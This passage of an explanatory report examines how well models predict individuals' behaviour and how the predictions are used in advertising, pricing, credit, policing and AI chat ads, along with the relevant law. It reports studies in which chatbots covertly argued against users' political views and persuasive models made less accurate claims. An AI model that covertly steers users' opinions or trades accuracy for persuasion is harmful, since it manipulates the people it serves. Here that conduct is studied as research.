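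*N* is the number of different places the person visits. If Nadia visits 50 places and her entropy is 0.76 bits, less than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss, then Π is 0.93. No algorithm using that history could be right more than 93% of the time on average, but the formula doesn't show how to build one that reaches that limit.

The limit also depends heavily on what is being predicted. In *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016) studied phone data from 454 people at a Danish university. They first tried to predict which 50-metre square a person would occupy 15 minutes later. The limit was typically about 95%, and a simple model that used only the current location was right about 70% of the time. Always predicting that the person would stay put worked almost as well.

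They then asked which place the person would go to next, so that staying put no longer counted. The limit fell to about 68% and the simple model's accuracy to about 40%. Between 20% and 25% of moves were to places the person had never visited before, which a model based only on that person's past locations can't predict. *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) likewise attributes limits above 90% mostly to people staying where they are.

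Simple models can come close to the limit of predictability when the question is easy. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues calculated a limit of 88% for 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and reached 87% accuracy for one type of movement pattern. But according to Cuttone and colleagues, the models predicted only a person's last location of the day, to the nearest prefecture.

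### Time scale, outcome and measure

The results on movement and on life outcomes are compatible. They differ in time scale, type of outcome and how the researchers measured success.

| What the model predicts | Measure | Complex or learned model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location in 15 minutes | Accuracy | About 70% | About 70% (stay put) |
| Next place visited | Accuracy | About 40% | About 30% (most visited place) |
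| Child within three years (survey) | F1 | 0.76 | 0.64 (stated intention) |
| School grades six years later | *R*² | About 0.2 | Slightly lower (four variables) |

Little can change in 15 minutes, whereas in six years a parent can die or a family can move. Routine actions also give a model far more examples to learn from. Nadia's phone may have recorded a thousand evenings at home, but her records may contain no earlier job loss. Buying energy gels every month is routine too, which helps to explain why shops and banks get useful predictions from the same methods that predict life outcomes poorly.

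The same predictions can look excellent or poor depending on the measure used. The best register model in PreFer was correct for roughly 87% of people, but predicting no births at all would have been correct for 85%. A model can also seem more accurate than it is when the quantity it predicts changes slowly. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) uses the term "illusory predictability" for forecasts of scientists' h-index, a measure of how often others cite their work, because the index accumulates over a career and so stays close to its previous value.

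### Audits of commercial profiles

Companies that buy profiles from data brokers often can't check them. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (2019), the marketing researchers Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield tested more than 90 *audience segments* from 19 brokers. A segment is a group of people who supposedly share a trait, such as being male or interested in sport. On average, the share of people with the desired trait was between 0% and 77% higher in the segments than in a random selection. If a quarter of the population has the trait, a 77% increase raises the share to 44%, so most people in the segment still don't have it. The researchers concluded that segments were often not worth their price, except when used for expensive advertising space.

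Another 2019 study, *Auditing Offline Data Broker Information via Facebook's Advertising System* by Venkatadri and colleagues, used targeted advertisements to find out which attributes brokers had supplied about its participants. The participants themselves rated more than 40% of these attributes "not at all accurate". Some of these errors may come from linking records to the wrong person and others from inferring the wrong trait.

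These audits are several years old and cover brokers, which often work with fragmented data. They provide little evidence of how accurately a large platform can profile a user who has been logged in for years.

### Who is misjudged most

The models are more accurate for some groups than for others. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues found that brokers were more likely to have profiles of people who had higher incomes or lived in affluent areas, and that these profiles were more often accurate. The digital twins in the Columbia study had a similar bias.

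People far from the average are harder to predict in any group. In the Fragile Families Challenge, this was true of children with unusually high or low grades. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four language models predicted life satisfaction less accurately than ordinary regressions, and their errors were largest for the least satisfied people. If a health service used such predictions to decide whom to help, it could overlook those who needed help most.

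A model's flags can also be right more often for one group than for another, even when its recall and false-positive rate are the same for both. Suppose 10% of the shop's customers in one age group are pregnant and 1% in another. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, 47% of the flags in the first group are right, but only 7% in the second.

A small study from October 2026, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), showed that language models can confidently misjudge someone who doesn't fit a stereotype. Lee used three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, while the oldest joked about ice hockey tickets. Lee repeatedly asked six models to match the answers to the writers' ages and sexes and to state their confidence. Random guessing would get a third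 of the matches right.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Gave the 17-year-old's answer to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

The models did much worse when they had to estimate the 17-year-old's age without a list of options. Gemini did best, with 33% of its estimates within three years, and the three weakest models were never that close. The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. Three models, including Gemini, tended to give higher confidence ratings when they were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 tended to give higher ratings when it was right, and the link was weak.

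Three texts can't show how often models misjudge people's ages, particularly as these writers' styles didn't match their ages. Repeating the test hundreds of times shows only that the models make the same mistake consistently. Lee also didn't test how well human readers would do. But the situation is common, since many teenagers write formally for a teacher. Telling Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology exam reduced its accuracy from 94% to 69%.

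### Does inaccuracy make the models harmless?

If six in seven of the shop's pregnancy flags are wrong, a flag reveals little about Nadia. An advertisement for clothes she doesn't need takes a moment of her attention. One could therefore argue that people should worry only about accurate models, and that errors even protect their privacy.

This argument is somewhat persuasive when the harm comes from revealing a true fact, because someone who sees Nadia's flag can't be sure she is pregnant. But the flag has raised the probability from 2% to 14%, and the 1,600 pregnant customers receive letters that other people in their homes may open.

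The argument fails when the harm comes from how someone acts on the prediction. Suppose an employer obtained the shop's list and rejected every job applicant on it. If all the flagged customers applied, the employer would reject 9,800 people who weren't pregnant and 1,600 who were. The errors would harm many more people and still leave most of the pregnant applicants unprotected. The employer would also be unlikely to notice the errors, because it would never see how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

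Similar errors can occur in advertising. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that firms can use profiles to exclude people from a campaign. Someone who never sees an offer because their profile is wrong has no reason to suspect the error or ask for a correction.

Salganik and colleagues think their results should concern governments that use predictions in criminal justice and child protection. They recommend checking whether predictions can be accurate enough for the decision, and whether a complex model does better than a simple one or a human expert. Lundberg and colleagues advise decision-makers to pay less attention to accuracy and more to whether acting on the predictions improves outcomes.

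## What the models are used for and what they do to the people modelled

The same purchase records could bring Nadia a discount code, a higher price or a refused loan, depending on who uses them and for what.

| Use | What the model predicts | Who acts on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A click or a purchase | Advertiser or platform |
| Campaigning | Party support, turnout, openness to persuasion | Political campaign |
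| Pricing | How much someone will pay | Retailer |
| Credit | A missed payment | Lender |
| Insurance | The cost of future claims | Insurer |
| Hiring | Performance or length of stay in a job | Employer |
| Policing | Involvement in violence | Police officers |
| Immigration | A breach of visa conditions | Visa officials |
| Fraud detection | A false payment or claim | Bank or benefits agency |

### Advertising and the Facebook experiments

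Advertisers benefit from models that find likely buyers, as Meta's 4.3% rise in purchases and similar actions showed, though finding someone already inclined to buy is different from changing their mind. Users benefit too. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that advertising pays for free email, translation and news, and that many people prefer targeted advertisements to random ones.

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether knowing someone's personality helps to influence them. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by a single Like. Fans of "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted, for example, and fans of "Stargate" introverted. The researchers showed both audiences lively and quiet advertisements for the same beauty retailer.

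The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. When the advertisement matched the audience, about 15 people in 100,000 bought something, compared with 10 when it didn't. That is an increase of 54%, but only one extra purchase for roughly every 19,000 people reached. Matching made no difference to clicks.

In a second experiment, matching advertisements to people's openness to experience increased installations of a crossword app by 31%. The gain came from people low in openness, of whom 0.96% installed the app after a matching advertisement and 0.41% after a mismatched one. Among people high in openness, the mismatched advertisement did slightly better. In a third experiment, a calm message for a puzzle game led to 15% more installations among a mostly introverted audience than the company's usual message.

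Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that nobody had randomised who saw which advertisement. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software chose which members saw each advertisement, favouring people who were likely to respond. Suppose that 30 in 100,000 frequent shoppers and 10 in 100,000 other people buy, whichever advertisement they see. If frequent shoppers make up three-quarters of those who see the quiet advertisement but only a quarter of those who see the lively one, the quiet one will get 25 purchases per 100,000 people and the lively one 15. The quiet one will look 67% better, even though the choice of advertisement made no difference to what anyone bought. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) describes the same problem in platforms' own testing tools.

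Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Another group of critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the findings refuted psychological targeting. *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018) rejected that argument. The matching advertisement did better in both of the beauty retailer's audiences, which supports Matz and colleagues because one generally better advertisement can't explain that pattern. They also controlled for age, but this doesn't remove differences in how often people shop. The 54% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the advertiser gained from the whole system, but a doubtful one of how much the wording influenced people.

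### Personalised persuasion by language models

Until recently, a person had to write a separate message for each type of recipient. Language models can now write these messages at almost no cost. Trials of such messages since 2024 seem to contradict each other, partly because they measured different things.

Some studies asked people to judge messages tailored to personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 wrote iPhone advertisements for different personalities. People tended to find the advertisements more persuasive when they matched their own level of openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, but matching on agreeableness had no such effect. Telling people that an AI had tailored the text made no significant difference. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky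 (2024) also found an advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that pop-up warnings don't remove this advantage.

However, people can like a message without changing their opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave to charity.

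Trials that measured opinions directly have mostly found little benefit from personal data. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write short messages on four political issues, using up to nine details about the reader, such as age and party. On average, tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points, a generic message by 6.2, and messages tailored to the wrong details by 3.1. The tailored messages did not differ significantly from either alternative, and using more details did not make them more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

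Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that such demographic details are too crude and that psychological traits would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that real campaigns have demographic details but seldom psychological ones. They agreed that richer data might produce an effect.

The best-known large effect comes from online debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's demographic details. GPT-4 with these details had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. If a human opponent had a 50% chance of doing so, an 81% increase in odds would give GPT-4 a 64% chance.

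This result comes from comparing a well-informed model with a human, so it combines the effect of the data with GPT-4's general skill at arguing. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), reports that GPT-4 without the details also did better than humans, but the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. This suggests that the details helped, but doesn't establish by how much.

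*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of personal data in a much larger set of experiments, in which 19 language models talked to 76,977 British adults about politics. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and others were also trained on personal data. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average and never by more than 1. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence increased it by 2.3 points over a basic instruction to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

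### Why tailoring often adds so little

Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to different messages, and Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that they usually respond in similar ways. Suppose message A moves introverts' opinions by 6 points and extraverts' by 5, while message B moves introverts' by 4 and extraverts' by 6. If the two groups are equally large, sending everyone A moves opinion by 5.5 points on average. Perfect targeting would raise the average by only half a point, to 6. If the campaign classified only 60% of each group correctly, the average would be 5.4, less than if it sent everyone A.

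All these trials also showed participants a persuasive message directly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that had to wait until its argument fitted the conversation. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. Those who already had an AI assistant could bring a summary of their preferences from it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

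The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Only 60% of the covert group had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to make it more likely to come up. If the arguments had no effect on the other 40%, they moved opinions among the 60% by about 0.057, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The lack of opportunities to raise basic income therefore explains only part of the difference, and passing remarks probably persuade less than a sustained argument.

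The covert effect on a hypothetical ballot was 1 percentage point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. A company with hundreds of millions of users could decide a close election by causing a one-point shift, but this trial can't establish that the effect was real.

### Cambridge Analytica

The consultancy Cambridge Analytica is the most famous example of psychological targeting in politics. Facebook estimated that the app behind the consultancy's personality test collected data on up to 87 million people, including users' friends. The company added voter files and commercial data, and advertised that it had 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults.

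The British data protection regulator, the ICO, searched the company's offices and examined its computers. In a letter to Parliament in October 2020, it reported that the advertised figure may have been an exaggeration and that the company mostly used widely available methods. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff also doubted the models.

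Published research also suggests that the models are modestly accurate. The average correlation between predicted and measured personality is about 0.3. If both scores follow a bell curve, that correlation would place roughly 60% of people in the correct half of the population for a trait, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lesaja and Palmer state that Cambridge Analytica used these techniques to send tailored advertisements for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, but the New York Times reported in March 2017 that the company's executives had conceded they never used personality profiles in that campaign. The ICO investigated how the company handled data and did not measure the company's effect on votes, so there is no good evidence that its personality models changed the result. The harm to privacy is much better established, because most of the people whose data the app collected had never installed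 it.

Other kinds of targeting may still help campaigns. Hackenburg and Margetts describe a study by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which choosing messages by people's demographic and political details worked better than other strategies, but only on some issues.

### Individual prices

When the sports shop sends Nadia a discount code, it is already giving her an individual price, because customers without a code pay more for the same shoe. Businesses can buy software to do this on a large scale. *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (2025), by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, draws on documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The six companies together had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops and online casinos.

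Some of these tools set one price for a whole store, while others can use a shopper's location, browsing and past purchases to estimate how sensitive that shopper is to price. In one of the staff's examples, a pharmacy sends a promotion to occasional customers and withholds it from regular customers who would buy anyway. In another, a shop shows more expensive baby thermometers first to someone it has classified as a new parent. That person may then spend more even though the shop hasn't changed any prices.

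The law firm BCLP points out in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that these examples are hypothetical. The FTC said in its press release that personal details "can be frequently used" to charge people different prices, but the staff paper gives no figure for how often. Some suppliers denied that their tools set individual prices. Several suppliers claimed that their products increased clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, but better-chosen prices that are the same for every customer could have the same effect. The staff had not yet reached firm conclusions about the effect on what consumers pay.

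In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative published a test in which more than 400 volunteers looked up the same groceries at the same time on the delivery service Instacart. Prices for the same item differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said the differences came from randomised price tests, not personal data. The test showed that people saw different prices, but not that anyone had predicted how much each person would pay.

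In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra estimated how prices based on such predictions would affect profit and customers. The recruitment site ZipRecruiter charged new business customers randomly chosen prices, which showed how different kinds of business responded. Prices based on each business's characteristics were predicted to earn 19% more profit than the best single price. More than 60% of customers would have paid less than that single price, but customers as a whole would have been worse off.

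### Credit, insurance and hiring

Lenders can benefit from ordinary behavioural data. Tobias Berg, Valentin Burg and colleagues studied more than 250,000 purchases at a German online shop in *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020). A model based on ten simple details, such as the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase, predicted unpaid bills with an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.683 for a credit agency's score. Using both raised the AUC to 0.736. The details also predicted unpaid bills among customers without an agency score, whom a lender might otherwise reject. But someone with a mistaken credit score can be refused a phone contract as well as a loan.

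Car insurers use driving records in a similar way. In January 2025, the FTC alleged that General Motors had collected data on drivers' locations and behaviour, such as hard braking and late-night trips, without proper consent, and sold it to agencies whose reports insurers used to set prices or refuse cover. Some of the drivers may well have been riskier than average, but they were complaining that their driving data had been shared without their knowledge.

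There is fairly good evidence that these models improve hiring for simple jobs. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that new employees stayed about 15% longer when 15 companies introduced a test that predicted job performance, and that managers who often overruled the test made worse hires. Evidence of harm is harder to obtain, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. In May 2025, an American judge allowed applicants over 40 to pursue a collective claim that Workday's screening software had disadvantaged them because of their age. Workday denies this, and the judge did not rule on whether it was true.

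### Policing, immigration and fraud

Chicago's police tried to prevent shootings with a list of 426 people whom a model rated most at risk of gun violence, based largely on who had been arrested with whom. *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), an evaluation of the pilot by the American research organisation RAND, found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. It also found that officers had received little guidance on what to do with the list, and suggested that some had used it to look for suspects.

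Until 2020, the British Home Office used software to sort visa applications into three levels of risk, partly by nationality, so that staff could spend less time on those rated low-risk. Campaigners argued that the system reinforced itself, because refusing applicants from a country could raise the risk rating of later applicants from there. The Home Office withdrew it before a court could rule. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to search student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas. Such a model could mistake a quotation or criticism of Hamas for support, and the student could lose the right to stay in the country.

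Fraud detection offers a clearer benefit, since banks can later check many of their predictions. Revolut's model has higher recall, so the bank stops more thefts from its customers, though a customer whose genuine payment it blocks may be unable to pay at a till. Mistakes by public agencies can be much more serious. The Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit claims for checking, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and drove many of them into debt. The model only selected whom to check, but strict rules and officials' decisions turned small mistakes on a form into demands to repay a whole year's benefit.

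British officials found that a model they use to look for fraud in requests for advance benefit payments selected people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Department for Work and Pensions released its internal assessment of the model in 2024.

### Harm from accuracy and harm from error

Wrongful suspicion and wrongful refusal come from error, so a more accurate model would have spared some of the Dutch parents. But exposure generally gets worse as a model becomes more accurate. For example, anyone who sees the sports shop's flag on a pregnant customer can be surer that it is right.

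Manipulation also depends on a prediction that is at least partly right. Matz and colleagues warn that advertisers could aim casino advertisements at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. The FTC staff describe a betting site that detects when a visitor moves the cursor to close the page and shows a pop-up of popular matches. Both examples are hypothetical, but the weak average effects in the persuasion trials don't rule them out, because a message that barely affects most people could still seriously harm a few who are struggling to stop gambling.

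The right to correct one's data protects people against errors, but not against accurate predictions, such as when a shop correctly identifies a new parent as too rushed to compare prices. Some harm requires no prediction. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes "chilling effects", in which people who suspect they are being monitored hesitate to look up an illness or read about a political subject. Someone who avoids a medical website for this reason loses the information even if no company has profiled them.

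## Why the models are spreading and what the law restrains

Companies and public agencies keep adopting person-level models even though many of the predictions are wrong about the individual. The usual explanations are revenue, falling costs, a new supply of data and competition. Another is that the companies selling predictions exaggerate how good the predictions are.

### Small gains on large sales

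Meta reports that its newer advertising models, including the one that summarises thousands of a user's actions, raised conversions (purchases or other actions that the advertiser wants) by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. Meta earned about $196 billion from advertising in 2025, so if advertisers' spending rose in line with conversions, each 1% increase in conversions would bring in nearly $2 billion more a year.

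Suppose the sports shop makes 20 euros on a pair of shoes, and one in 1,000 people who see its advertisement buys a pair. Showing the advertisement once is then worth up to 2 cents to the shop. If the platform chooses viewers better and purchases rise by 3%, that value rises to 2.06 cents, and competition between shops will tend to push the price of showing an advertisement up towards it. The extra 0.06 cents matters to a platform that shows billions of advertisements. A shop with sales of a million euros and a 20% margin would earn only 6,000 euros more from a 3% rise in sales, much less than an engineer's salary. This is one reason platforms build such models and most shops only pay to use them.

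Meta gives no starting date, test design or margin of error for the percentage gains it reports, which it describes as the cumulative result of several improvements. It had already credited its large model, GEM, with 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025, and it doesn't explain whether the newer figures include these. Meta doesn't give the costs either, but it says the computation used to train GEM quadrupled in 12 months and occupies several thousand of the latest chips. A model can raise conversions by finding people who were about to buy anyway, which helps the platform's statistics more than the advertiser.

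The seven-day test at Teads is better evidence, because the company split its traffic in half and gave both halves equal advertising budgets. Vernier and colleagues report that clicks per advertisement shown rose by 2.13%, with an 80% confidence interval from 1.55% to 3.17%. The usual 95% interval would be about 50% wider but would probably still exclude zero. The cost per click fell by 1.13%.

The fall in cost per click measures what advertisers gained better than the rise in clicks per advertisement shown. Advertisers paid about 1% more for each advertisement shown (1.0213 × 0.9887 = 1.0098), so an advertiser that spent the same budget got about 1.1% more clicks, not 2.1%. Teads also recorded 2.37% more visits to advertisers' sites per advertisement shown, but did not report purchases or its own profit.

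### Cheaper to predict, but not to check

Reusing an embedding spreads the cost of building it. The final pre-training of the Teads encoder took less than 13 hours, and the encoder improved two differently designed click models and the model that predicts whether Teads will win an auction. If a separate behavioural model cost 40,000 euros for each use, and a shared encoder cost 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for each use, the shared encoder would be cheaper from the third use onwards. Ten uses would cost 150,000 euros instead of 400,000. A company that already has an encoder can therefore add predictions that would not have justified the cost of a separate model.

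Language models have also cut the cost of collecting training data. Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers who had taken psychological tests before they could predict anyone's personality. The sports shop could use a general language model to infer traits from its customers' emails without collecting any test results. If 100,000 customers had each written 1,000 tokens, and the model cost 1 euro per million tokens, processing all the emails would cost 100 euros.

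Checking the answers would cost far more. Suppose 2% of customers have a certain trait, and the shop wants to know how many of them the model finds. To find 100 such people, the shop would have to survey about 5,000 customers at random. At 5 euros each, that would cost 25,000 euros. Many buyers will probably skip this step, so cheap predictions are likely to spread faster than evidence that they work.

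### Conversations with AI assistants

A search for "marathon plan" shows that Nadia is interested in running. If she asks an assistant for help, she may add that she is recovering from an operation, has 150 euros to spend and wants to impress her sister. Chats can contain reasons and intentions that companies previously had to guess.

Meta uses them for advertising most directly. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its assistant to help choose the posts and advertisements people see in most regions. It says it does not use sensitive topics, such as philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, to select advertisements. Conversations on WhatsApp affect a person's other accounts only if the person has linked the accounts. Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users can't opt out. In October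 2025, 36 organisations signed EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025).

Instagram changed its privacy policy on the planned date. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that the new policy also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user. If Ana asks for advice on a birthday present for Nadia, the company may learn something about Nadia from a conversation she took no part in.

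On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States for users of ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, users who have personalisation switched on may see advertisements chosen using their past chats and ChatGPT's "memory", the details it keeps about a user between conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says this memory can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. The advertising page doesn't mention connected apps, so it is unclear whether information from a user's emails could affect the advertisements they see.

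The rules are stricter in Europe, where ChatGPT advertisements were due to start in late August 2026, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). According to Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), OpenAI's European policy requires consent for advertisements based on past chats. Without consent, OpenAI uses the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. Until people agree to personalisation, they see advertisements selected by current topic, as Pogorelec described in August. Personalised advertisements are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, according to OpenAI's help page.

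OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never the chats. Advertisements don't appear near conversations about health or politics, or in accounts identified as belonging to under-18s. OpenAI identifies these accounts with a model that estimates age from signals such as the hours when someone uses ChatGPT and the topics they discuss. Protecting children from targeted advertising therefore requires a person-level behavioural model of every user. Advertisers can also reach chosen people by uploading their contact details, which most users probably don't know, as Cox (2026) observes in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*.

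**Google** personalises answers but had no advertisements in its Gemini app in early December 2026. Gemini can refer to past chats. Since January 2026, Google has offered Personal Intelligence, which draws on a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches if the user connects them.

None of these announcements shows how much chats improve predictions. Chats may be less useful than they seem if most purchases follow habits that shops and card networks can already see. The commercial motive is clearer, since OpenAI says advertisements help pay for the computers that serve hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would otherwise bring in no revenue.

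### Rivals, bundles and the cost of refusing

Competition can spread a technology even if it leaves every company worse off. Suppose two sports shops each earn 100,000 euros a year. A targeting model costs 4,000 euros and takes 10,000 euros of profit from a rival that doesn't have one. If only one shop buys the model, it earns 106,000 euros and the other earns 90,000. If both buy it, neither takes profit from the other, and each earns 96,000. Each shop earns 6,000 euros more by buying the model, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither bought it.

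It is hard to tell whether such a race is happening. Nubank, Visa, Revolut and JPMorgan all described similar payment models in 2025 and 2026, which is equally consistent with a race and with each company having tested the method and found it profitable.

Companies also compete for access to the apps where people talk. Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and later let them back for a fee. In June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to give them free access during its investigation (Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026). The order can last up to three years, and the Commission rejected Meta's argument that rivals didn't need WhatsApp (MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The case concerns competition, not profiling, but its outcome will affect which companies receive people's conversations.

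Users usually accept personalisation as part of a service they want for other reasons. Someone on ChatGPT's free plan can refuse all advertisements, but then gets fewer messages and loses tools such as image generation. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta 200 million euros for making Europeans choose between personalised advertising and a paid subscription. Meta later agreed to offer an option that uses less personal data. High acceptance rates are weak evidence that people like being profiled, because those who refuse lose something immediately, while the benefit of privacy is distant and uncertain.

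### Have sellers oversold prediction?

Buyers may also adopt models that don't work. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) studied what happened when eBay stopped buying advertisements next to searches for its own name. Free search results replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks. Ordinary sales reports had credited the advertisements with bringing in customers who were already trying to reach eBay.

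Better measurement doesn't easily solve this. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao (2015) analysed 25 large advertising experiments and found that the typical confidence interval for return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an advertiser can't tell a very profitable campaign from one that lost money, so it can't easily catch a seller who exaggerates.

Overselling is a convincing explanation for the trade in broker segments, many of which Neumann and colleagues found were not worth their price. It may also explain the sale of personality scores to employers, who never see how rejected applicants would have performed. It is less convincing for a bank's fraud model or Meta's advertising system, because the bank and Meta can measure results over millions of cases. They have good reason to believe that their models make money, but a profitable model can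 still be wrong about Nadia.

### Four places where a law can act

A law can restrict the data a company collects, the inferences it draws, the models it keeps or the decisions it takes. Most existing rules apply to data and decisions.

| Rule | What it mainly restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | Data and automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
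| Bans in the EU's AI Act | Certain inferences and uses | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Models used for important decisions | Postponed |
| EU Digital Omnibus, data part | Would loosen rules on data | Proposal |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Data and inferences | In force since 2020 |
| California rules on automated decisions | Decisions | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
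| California Delete Act | Brokers' data | Brokers have had to process requests since 1 August 2026 |
| US orders to delete models | Models | Bind only the companies named |
| New York pricing law | Disclosure of individual prices | In force since November 2025 |

### European rules on scores and inferences

The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, including information a company has inferred. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal that person's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules for sensitive data applied. The ruling could apply to many models. If a Like for Britney Spears slightly raises the predicted probability that a man is gay, the Like is arguably sensitive data too. Courts have not settled how strong such a link must be for the stricter rules to apply.

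People also have an unconditional right to stop companies from profiling them for direct marketing. Article 22 forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent.

In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the Court of Justice held that this rule applies to credit agencies, but only when the lender draws strongly on the agency's score. Agencies had argued that the rule didn't concern them because they only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The judges reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in protection, because the lender often doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it. A lender can still try to avoid the ruling by showing that the score was one consideration among several.

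In February 2025, the Court decided what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as a poor risk. The judges held that people are entitled to an account they can understand of how the agency used their data to rate them. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not. If the agency claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

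This kind of explanation is easy to give for the sports shop's simple model. Without Friday's visit to the shoe's page, Nadia's predicted probability of buying would have been 0.23 instead of 0.40. A useful explanation is much harder to give when the input is an embedding of 2,048 numbers, because Nadia could not act on advice to change one of them.

The AI Act bans a few inferences outright. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The Act also bans harmful manipulation, some forms of social scoring, and predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime. These bans are narrow. The ban on biometric sorting, for example, stops a company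 from inferring a man's sexual orientation from his face, but not from his Likes. The Digital Services Act partly fills this gap by forbidding platforms to target advertisements using profiling based on sensitive data, or to show minors any advertisements based on profiling.

The Act allows other systems but classes them as high-risk, including those that assess job applicants, creditworthiness or claims for public benefits. Their makers will have to document and test them and allow for human oversight. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk within the areas the Act lists.

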